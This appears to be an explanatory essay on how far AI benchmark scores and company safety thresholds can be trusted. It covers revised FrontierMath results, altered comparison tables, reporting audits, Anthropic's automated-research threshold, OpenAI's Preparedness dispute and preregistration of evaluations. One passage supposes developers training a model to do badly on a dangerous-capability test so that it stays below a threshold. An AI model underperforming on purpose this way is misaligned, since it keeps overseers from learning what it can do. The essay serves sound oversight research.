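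Both scores now look less exact because many of the benchmark's problems have since been changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a second version, released in June 2026, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. These changes affect 42% of the benchmark, so neither the 25% nor the 10% score can be compared directly with a score on the new version. AI has since gone far past both results, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version's hardest tier in September 2026. Although the December 2024 score was a good early sign of what AI would soon do in mathematics, it was a poor guide to the model that customers got four months later.

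### Changing the comparison

A model's reported lead can grow without any change in its own score if the scores listed for other models are lowered. When OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September 2026, its blog post also listed scores on the hardest FrontierMath tier for its older model GPT-5.6 Sol and for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Forlini compared archived copies of the post and found that the scores for these two models kept changing.

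| Model | First version | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 went from about 10 percentage points to 20, then a few hours later to 15. The tier has only 41 private problems, and the percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 41. Fable 5.1 appears to have gone from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34, so a change of four answers doubled the lead.

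Some of the changes made Astra compare less favorably. OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a medical benchmark by between one and two points. It also raised its own older model's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered changing it back because the higher score used a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of how the available models perform. Changes in both directions fit that explanation better than a plan to make Astra look good, but they don't rule out that somebody looked harder for errors in the unflattering numbers.

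According to the post's small print, scores were "the maximum at any effort", but readers couldn't check whether every model got the same number of tries. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because models and settings still change before a launch. He would like companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

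Leaving out a comparison can matter as much as changing one. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its results on chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the scores of human experts. The model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Even so, a reader worried about biological weapons would learn more from the human scores than from Gemini's small improvement over its predecessor.

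### How broad a claim a score supports

The o3 result can be stated in at least three ways:

- A pre-release system using a lot of computing power solved 25% of a particular set of problems.
- o3 can solve 25% of FrontierMath.
- AI can do a quarter of the work of research mathematicians.

The second and third claims each sound like a mild simplification of the one before. The first was true as far as anyone knows, apart from errors in the problems. The second did not hold for the version of o3 that people could use. The third was never tested, because FrontierMath problems require an answer that a program can check, often a whole number, while much of a mathematician's work is choosing questions and proving things.

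A reassuring claim can also be too broad. OpenAI's report on o3 included the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from several, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have a ceiling effect that hid this difference. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends the harder version, but it published that recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it. Still, anyone who took the equal scores as evidence of no added danger was misled.

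Readers sometimes can't tell what claim a score supports. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing an example question. As Reed and colleagues point out, the questions might test recall of facts or the ability to plan, and the same score would imply very different levels of danger depending on which they test.

### Evidence against a large general effect

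Cases like these are easy to remember but may not be typical. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that developers inflate the scores they care about. If developers do this, their models should look more capable on the benchmarks they advertise than on those they ignore.

To compare different benchmarks, the researchers put models and benchmarks on one scale. Their formula is:

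score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. When the formula is fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the estimated capability of the best models rises by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

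The researchers then counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it. To make the two groups similarly hard, they kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left 9 optimized-for benchmarks and 10 others. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group, using one shared benchmark to align the scales, and repeated this with different shared benchmarks. On average, the estimates from the optimized-for group were 0.12 units higher, which is between two and three months of progress.

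To test whether chance could produce such a gap, they randomly split the benchmarks into two groups, 100 times for each shared benchmark. Random splits often gave gaps just as large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the result was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence against the idea that benchmark progress is mostly fake. If developers were gaining a year of apparent progress through tricks, the test would probably have detected it. It could easily have missed smaller effects. With 19 benchmarks, the gap would have needed to be at least about 0.2 units, or more than four months of progress, to be statistically significant (a rough calculation from the average p-value).

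The test also has limitations that more data wouldn't fix. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so if every company inflated its score on a benchmark by the same amount, the benchmark would just look easier. A benchmark counts as advertised even if only one company mentioned it, and developers may train for benchmarks whose scores they never publish, which would make the two groups less distinct. An average over many models is also weak evidence about any one of them.

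Many of the scores came from tests that Epoch AI ran itself with consistent settings, so they wouldn't show what a company gained by publishing its best run. The benchmarks also didn't include Chatbot Arena. The finding is therefore compatible with what happened with Llama 4 and o3. It suggests that selective reporting distorts particular scores and close rankings much more than it distorts estimates of the overall pace of AI progress.

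### What model reports leave out

Developers could settle many of these arguments by reporting more about each test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies and elsewhere. It has six parts:

- what threat the test relates to, and what result would raise or remove concern
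- how the test was built and graded
- which version of the model was tested, with what safeguards and how much elicitation
- typical scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how humans or another comparison group performed
- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind

A company can keep dangerous details out of its report if an independent body sees them and vouches for them. The checklist covers only how well a test is reported, so a poor test with thorough documentation would still do well on it.

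Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write the checklist, used it to audit reports on three models from spring 2025: o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one of the three reports. Each company's best-documented test did much worse on its own, at least partly meeting 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind.

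No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have led to a different conclusion about risk. (A proposal to register such evidence in advance belongs with the companies' safety policies.)

The audit used a checklist that the companies hadn't seen when they wrote their reports, and the auditors admit that other people could reasonably grade some items differently. They also picked three of the most detailed reports available, so the average report was probably worse. They had the impression that reports were getting more detailed over time.

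*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers far more results in much less depth, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It describes a system that gathers published scores into a standard record and marks what is missing. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, most often the maximum output length or the temperature. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a model's score on the same benchmark, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers gave none.

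Some of this may come from how the data were collected. The system takes most of its data from leaderboards and existing databases, which may omit a setting described in a long PDF. The figures therefore show what a reader can easily find, which is probably less than developers have disclosed.

Outside checks are rare too. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. How often reports disagree depends on what is counted. Scores from different parties were more than 5% apart for 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporter, but for 51.9% of the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same measure. Someone could therefore make AI scores look reliable or unreliable by choosing which figure to quote.

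### Runs that nobody mentions

Better reports would have helped with many of these problems. Naming the exact model would have warned people about Maverick, and a table of computing power would have made the o3 gap less surprising. A dated list of corrections would have saved Forlini from having to compare archived pages.

Disclosure helps much less with tests that a developer never mentions. A card for the best of 27 models could be complete and accurate in every field and still leave out the other 26. The STREAM checklist includes the number of runs, but readers have to trust the developer's count, and even an honest developer may not know whether to count a run that crashed or a prompt that someone dropped after ten minutes.

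Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private models only because they were answering questions from the public on a website Meta didn't run. When a company tests a model on its own computers, no outsider sees how many attempts the company makes. An independent body that already checks sensitive details for a report could also count the runs in the testing logs, but it would depend on the company to hand over all the logs.

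## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

A test result matters most when a company has promised to act on it. Company safety policies make such promises using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger duties such as tighter security, outside review or a delay. The policy describes the ability, and the company judges whether a model has reached the threshold, using evaluations as evidence.

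Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as of the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. One covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers AI that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

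A capability threshold works much like a forecast question, with its description as the resolution criterion and the evaluations as the resolution source. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also interprets the policy's wording, and both propose changes to it, subject to board approval. The company therefore writes the question, runs most of the tests, can edit the criteria and decides the answer, and it also bears the burden of a "yes". Its position is closest to that of a Manifold creator who has bet "no" on their own question. Metaculus bars authors from resolving their own questions.

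### What Anthropic means by "double"

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be reached in two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI.
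- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power normally triples each year and better methods make it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be about 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

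The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy described compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean either doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April.

The two meanings differ greatly. If computing power still triples, an 81-fold gain requires a 27-fold gain from better methods. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods would have to improve three times as fast as before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally to research. In that model, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast. Doubling their productivity would make methods improve only √2, or about 1.4, times as fast and speed up overall progress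 by about 1.2 times.

In July, Anthropic settled another ambiguity by deciding that the threshold isn't met if AI tools make progress twice as fast as it would be without them but other obstacles keep the overall rate the same. Its reason was that the trend might well continue instead of accelerating. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

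In both clarifications, Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach. It explained each one publicly, and the explanations fit the threshold's purpose. But in its next risk report, Anthropic assessed its models as of 15 July, only a week after the July change took effect.

### From "not yet" to "plausible"

Before the February rewrite, the relevant threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

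The new policy introduced regular risk reports, and in the first one Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026), which reviewed that part of the report, agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

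One of METR's main complaints was that a survey of Anthropic's staff had a small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer, which can matter in a small survey. Testers face the same choice when they decide how to count unreadable outputs.

By August the answer was much less clear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered two unreleased models as well as public ones. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements.

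The private version of the report expressed more doubt. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases accurately describe 1.97, but a reader of the public report could easily have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

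The stronger unreleased model, which Anthropic called Model 2, also appeared further ahead on some measures than on others. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress, on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, an earlier model. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2's capabilities because Anthropic built the model for internal research and didn't give it a broad range of skills.

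METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### Observed or expected

On the same day, METR released the wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found Anthropic progressing about twice as fast as before. The study drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and on interviews with about 15 employees. The public estimates are not enough to establish whether progress had doubled. The figure of 1.4 below comes from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and the other figures are in Brinsa's account.

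| Basis for the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of the capabilities index | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Same index, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 |

METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The interval around 1.9 reflects only uncertainty in each model's score, so it leaves out uncertainty about which models to include. The team's overall judgement also drew on evidence the public can't see, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

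METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. The policy requires double the *fastest* sustained rate, so the ratio relevant to the threshold could be lower than METR's.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had written in a filing for its planned public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had now met the threshold, and that it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

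This is defensible given the public numbers. Most estimates are a little under two, so a strict judge could reasonably decide that nobody had yet observed a doubling. The word "expect" let Anthropic act without settling that question. This is useful in a warning system because a company that waits for proof may have little time to prepare.

The policy doesn't specify how likely the doubling must be or how soon it must come. If any expected future doubling counts, a company that foresees one in five years has already met the condition on speed. But "expect" adds little to "observe" if the doubling must be near-certain and only weeks away. Anthropic's private August estimate was just under two, and AI was still improving, so someone could have argued then that Anthropic should expect a doubling within months. A clause such as "at least a 50% chance that progress over the next six months will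 be double the baseline" would have made that argument much easier to settle.

It is hard to judge how much Anthropic would have lost by saying earlier that it had reached the threshold. Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic must get outside review if its public risk report has major redactions. It can also have to delay development if it has a clear lead over competitors and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. However, Anthropic had already started some of the security projects it planned for this threshold, and METR was already reviewing its work. Since February, the policy has also treated the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't. That gives Anthropic less reason to deny reaching a threshold, but it also makes the threshold less useful as a safeguard.

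### GPT-5.3-Codex and the duties that follow

A company can accept that a model has reached a threshold and still disagree with its critics about what its safety policy then requires. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required. The group reads the framework as requiring models at that level to have protections against misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

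OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring those protections only when a model combines High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked such autonomy.

OpenAI's reading is coherent, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to do serious damage on its own. But this reading made the duty depend on a second ability, for which OpenAI had only indirect tests. If OpenAI had always intended that condition, it could have stated it before it had a model to release.

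The dispute also had a legal side, because California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Whether a company has broken the law can now depend on how an ambiguous clause is read. This gives companies a reason to write more clearly, but also to promise less.

### The case for discretion

Fixed tests go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic stopped using evaluations specified in advance and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The saturated tests in the August report support this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are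 getting harder to measure.

Rigid rules can also get in the way of careful testing or require unnecessary safeguards. Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations every three months, and the company once broke this rule by finishing three days late. It says the extra time let its staff get better performance out of the model, which is what a test for dangerous abilities needs. The same policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, didn't justify them.

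Developers can also game a fixed test. A developer that knows a score of 80% will trigger burdensome duties can put less effort into elicitation and stop at 78%, or train the model to do badly on that test. A judge who may consider any evidence is harder to fool, if the judge wants to know what the model can do.

### The case against

Mowshowitz wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing "should not count". People rushing to release a model will find reasons why their case is different, and a commitment is supposed to hold up against such reasons. He now takes safety policies "seriously" but not "literally". If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

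If he is right, outsiders can't learn much from the wording. They have to predict how the company's leaders will feel about a model, just as forecasters on the image bet had to predict how strict Edwin Chen would be.

Mowshowitz thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen their rules than they do now, especially when a model that might cross the threshold is already in development. He doesn't want to forbid loosening altogether, because companies wouldn't write strict rules if they could never relax them.

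The arguments for discretion are strongest for the choice of tests. Saturation is a good reason to replace a benchmark, but it doesn't justify letting the same two executives choose the new one, interpret the result and decide whether the model has reached the threshold. Saturation also shouldn't help a company conclude that a model is below the threshold, because a test can't show that a model lacks an ability when the model gets nearly everything right.

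### Publishing the evidence in advance

In their audit of model reports, Reed and colleagues propose a compromise in which a developer, before testing a model, would publish an indicative list of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. The list wouldn't be binding, and the developer could change its interpretation in light of new information. The STREAM checklist already asks developers to state whether they registered such evidence beforehand.

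Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" internally and that Anthropic has published thresholds for individual benchmarks. Neither company had told readers how it would combine the results. If a model passes three of five thresholds, readers can't tell whether the company should conclude that the model is dangerous.

A useful list for Anthropic's threshold on automated research would have to specify the analysis as well as the number. "An acceleration of at least 1.8" means little when defensible analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic could name the baseline period, the models to include and the assumption about task difficulty. It could also set a warning score for its researcher-substitution test and specify that a test stops counting as evidence of safety once models score above 90%.

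A company could still explain away a result it had listed as a warning, but it would have to publicly contradict its earlier statement. It could also choose lenient warning signs, but outsiders could object before the results came in.

### Outside review

METR's reviewers found things that readers of the public reports couldn't have, such as the miscounted survey answer and the private estimate close to two. Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the choice.

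The rules on when a review must happen are weaker. Anthropic must commission one only if it concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold *and* the public report leaves out important information. A company that wrongly decides a model is below the threshold therefore avoids the compulsory check on that decision. The Trust can ask for a review at any time, but Mowshowitz reports that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed the report anyway, but requiring a review whenever a company judges a model to be only just below the threshold would be more reliable than voluntary review.

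Reviewers also depend on the company for evidence and sometimes for permission to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

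Reviews can also arrive late. METR published its verdict on the 15 July models on 5 November, nearly four months later. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, that delay was equivalent to more than seven months of progress at the earlier pace.

### Change logs

Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to its policy, with reasons for the important ones, and publishes marked-up copies of most revisions. Outsiders can see from these records that both clarifications of the research threshold made it harder to reach. The August risk report also describes the changes made since the previous report.

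A log makes a convenient change in wording visible but doesn't prevent it. Kalshi goes further by fixing most terms of a contract once trading starts. An AI company could adopt a milder version of that rule by applying new wording only to models it hasn't started testing. For models already in testing, it could publish verdicts under both the old and new wording.

The July edit probably did not change the verdict in August. Anthropic estimated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research compared with having no AI help, so it could have answered no even under the broader reading that the edit ruled out. But its private estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and if the estimate had been slightly higher, the answer could have depended on the edit.

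## Preregistering an AI evaluation

Testers who preregister an evaluation publish a time-stamped plan before they see any results, which removes much of their freedom in interpreting those results. Readers can then separate confirmatory results, which test a claim fixed in advance, from exploratory ones, which someone noticed in data they had already seen. Medicine and psychology have used preregistration long enough for researchers to measure its effects, and the evidence is more mixed than advocates of preregistering AI experiments tend to suggest.

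### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

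All the later trials had registered their main outcome on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their investigators had been free to pick the main outcome afterwards, the share of positive trials might have been about the same as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care also improved over the period, which leaves less for a new treatment to add. Among trials whose main outcome was death or illness, 7 of the 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones. The drop therefore isn't explained by the many early trials that measured something easier to change, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery.

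Timing is a bigger problem for the idea that registration made the difference. The registry opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Many of them must have registered after they started, though before they published. Registration could still have stopped investigators from switching outcomes at the end, but it wasn't the clean advance commitment people often assume.

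### Switched outcomes and undisclosed changes

Registration doesn't stop researchers from reporting something other than what they planned. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared plans with papers for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It found discrepancies in 58 (87%). The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new.

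The 87% figure reflects a strict standard. A trial counted towards it if even one secondary outcome was missing, and the average trial had planned 12. About 19% of the trials left out a main outcome. Goldacre and colleagues accepted any change that a trial's paper disclosed, and they didn't judge whether undisclosed changes affected the conclusions.

They also sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter sent to them, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the papers broke.

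Psychologists have had similar trouble with preregistration. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined the first articles to earn a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. It excluded 11 of the 38 plans because the final version couldn't be identified or the plan lacked basic details such as the sample size or the analysis. In 24 of the remaining 27 studies, the researchers departed from the plan in some way without fully disclosing it. Most often they changed the analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

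Reviewers rarely catch such changes. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, which found the same problem in sports science, cites a check of 201 preregistered articles in the PLOS journals. Only 18% of the reviewers or editors had mentioned the preregistration in their reports.

### What preregistration changed in psychology

Even a loosely followed plan might reduce false positives. If so, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results and smaller effects than other studies. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by pairing each of 193 preregistered psychology studies with a similar non-preregistered study from the same year.

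The share of positive results was almost the same in the preregistered studies (69%) and the others (68%). The average effect was somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies (a correlation of 0.29, against 0.36), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.175). Far more of the preregistered studies had calculated how many participants they needed (55%, against 23%), and their median sample was nearly twice as large (216, against 116).

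Van den Akker and colleagues tested the hypotheses that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, and their data didn't support either one. Later authors sometimes cite the paper for the opposite finding. Vaccaro, for example, lists it among the evidence for both hypotheses.

The other papers Vaccaro cites did find a difference, but they included registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median effect of 0.16 in preregistered publications, less than half the figure for other publications. Registered reports don't explain the whole gap, because the 73 ordinary preregistered studies in the sample had an average effect of 0.22, nearly as small as the registered reports' 0.18. But Schäfer and Schwarz didn't match preregistered and other publications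 by topic, so they may have compared fields where effects differ anyway.

*Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of brain research, also found fewer significant results in preregistered studies, but only 26 of the 515 studies it covered mentioned a preregistration.

| Comparison | Positive without preregistration | Positive with preregistration |
|---|---|---|
| Large heart trials, main outcome | 57% | 8% |
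| Psychology, matched studies | 68% | 69% |
| Psychology, unmatched, with some registered reports | 79% | 64% |
| Brain studies with at least one significant result | 97% | 81% |

These comparisons are all observational. Psychology researchers mostly choose whether to preregister, and those who do may be more careful in other ways.

In September 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a 2023 paper that had seemed to show a much larger benefit. Protzko and colleagues had reported that when laboratories combined preregistration with large samples and other good practices, 86% of their attempts to replicate 16 new findings succeeded. *Registered report*, a 2023 survey of psychologists, cites this result as evidence that such practices "can drastically increase the replication rate". One of the journal's reasons for the retraction was that the team had not preregistered the analyses behind its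 main claim, although the article said it had. The 86% figure is therefore no longer evidence that preregistration works, though the retraction doesn't show that it fails.

### Testing before the plan is lodged

Anyone can test a released AI model before registering an evaluation plan, whereas a drug company can't learn how a trial will turn out without treating patients. A researcher could try several versions of an evaluation, register the one that worked, follow the plan exactly and get the predicted result. Readers couldn't distinguish this from an honest test. Registration forms ask whether data collection has begun, but readers have to trust the answer.

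Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because cost no longer discourages researchers from trying one version after another. Vaccaro is responding to Horton and colleagues, quoted as arguing that preregistration has little benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". People who review existing studies can also reanalyse the data for almost nothing, yet they now routinely register their plans. That comparison is only partly reassuring, since reviewers can also read the studies before registering.

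### Preregistering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose to solve this by running the real test on a model that isn't out yet. Their protocol is meant for research that uses a language model as a measuring tool, for example to label thousands of documents. It has four steps:

1. Develop the procedure on current models, with as much trial and error as it needs.
2. Publish the full plan, including the prompts, the settings, the analysis and a definition of which future models are eligible.
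3. Wait until a company releases an eligible model.
4. Run the plan on the first one released, and treat that result as the confirmatory one.

Defining the eligible models is hard because companies keep adding and retiring product lines. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits on criteria such as price, benchmark scores and the share of unreadable answers. The plan should also cover what happens if a company launches a new family. An outsider should be able to tell from the plan whether any given release qualifies. Otherwise, a researcher who dislikes a result could exclude the model as special-purpose and wait for another.

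Researchers tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The reviews predated widely available chatbots, so the correct share of AI-written reviews was zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change what these people ate, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time.

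They then imagined a researcher who wants to find AI-written reviews, or a diet that works, and can choose among 11 configurations. Some used leading prompts, such as one suggesting that polished wording may be a sign of AI, while others changed the randomness setting or gave the model ten items at once. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

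Across 20 models from four companies, 23 manipulations succeeded on the reviews, and 17 of them (73.9%) failed on the next model released. On the diaries, 32 of 44 (72.7%) failed. With so few cases, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-50s to the mid-80s.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They filed a plan on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model, GPT 5.4, six failed on Grok.

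That count depends on which OpenAI model the researchers used, though the protocol looks good with either one. GPT 5.4 had come out shortly before the plan, which didn't list it among the models already tested. If the researchers had used GPT 5.3, the previous OpenAI model, there would have been five successful manipulations and all five would have failed.

Waiting for a new model is not enough without a preregistered plan. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be manipulated by at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who only delayed the study could search the configurations again. The protocol also did not seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built diary sets in which the second day really did have fewer calories more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a repeat with the same model did. The median wait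 for a new model was about ten days.

### What the 3-point threshold measures

The diary threshold is low. With 100 pairs, a result must reach 59% to be statistically significant in a one-sided test, but Thomas and colleagues counted any result of 53% or higher. Tossing a fair coin 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. Many of the 44 "manipulations" may therefore be noise, which would usually disappear on the next model whatever the protocol.

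The full table of results supports this. Of 184 usable diary results, 44 (24%) reached the threshold. In 27% of cases, a configuration that had reached it on one model reached it again on the next, barely more often than a configuration picked at random. Only two results reached 59%, and neither configuration reached it again on the next model.

This result partly favors the protocol, because searching for a configuration on an old model gained the imaginary researcher almost nothing on the new one. But the diary task contains too few strong manipulations to show whether the protocol would stop one.

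The review task is a better test. About 12% of its results reached the 3% threshold, while configurations that had reached it on one model did so on the next 26% of the time, so the search still helped a little. Thomas and colleagues chose the low diary threshold to detect small shifts with only 100 items. They also tried other thresholds and found that the protocol worked well unless the threshold was very low.

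### Developers with early access

The protocol treats an unreleased model as if it didn't exist yet. That is roughly true for a university researcher, but not for the company that built the model. Grok 4.20 came out six days after Thomas and colleagues registered their plan, so xAI almost certainly had a working version by then. An xAI employee could have tried all 11 configurations on it and registered the best one before the release. Outside partners who test models before release could do the same.

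Companies have a more basic difficulty with the protocol. A developer announcing a score, or deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, needs a result for that particular model and can't get it by testing the next one. A researcher who uses AI to label documents, by contrast, may not mind which model does the labelling.

A plan can still bind a developer if somebody else controls part of the test. For example, an outside laboratory could publish the plan and keep the questions secret until the developer has finished the model. The laboratory would then run the test once and publish the score. This works only if the developer does not change the model afterwards, which the laboratory could check by testing the released version again.

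A fixed procedure can also work badly with a new model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave no usable results on either task under any of the 11 configurations. Researchers labelling documents can move on to the next model, as the plan allowed, but a safety tester who gets unusable answers learns nothing about what the model can do.

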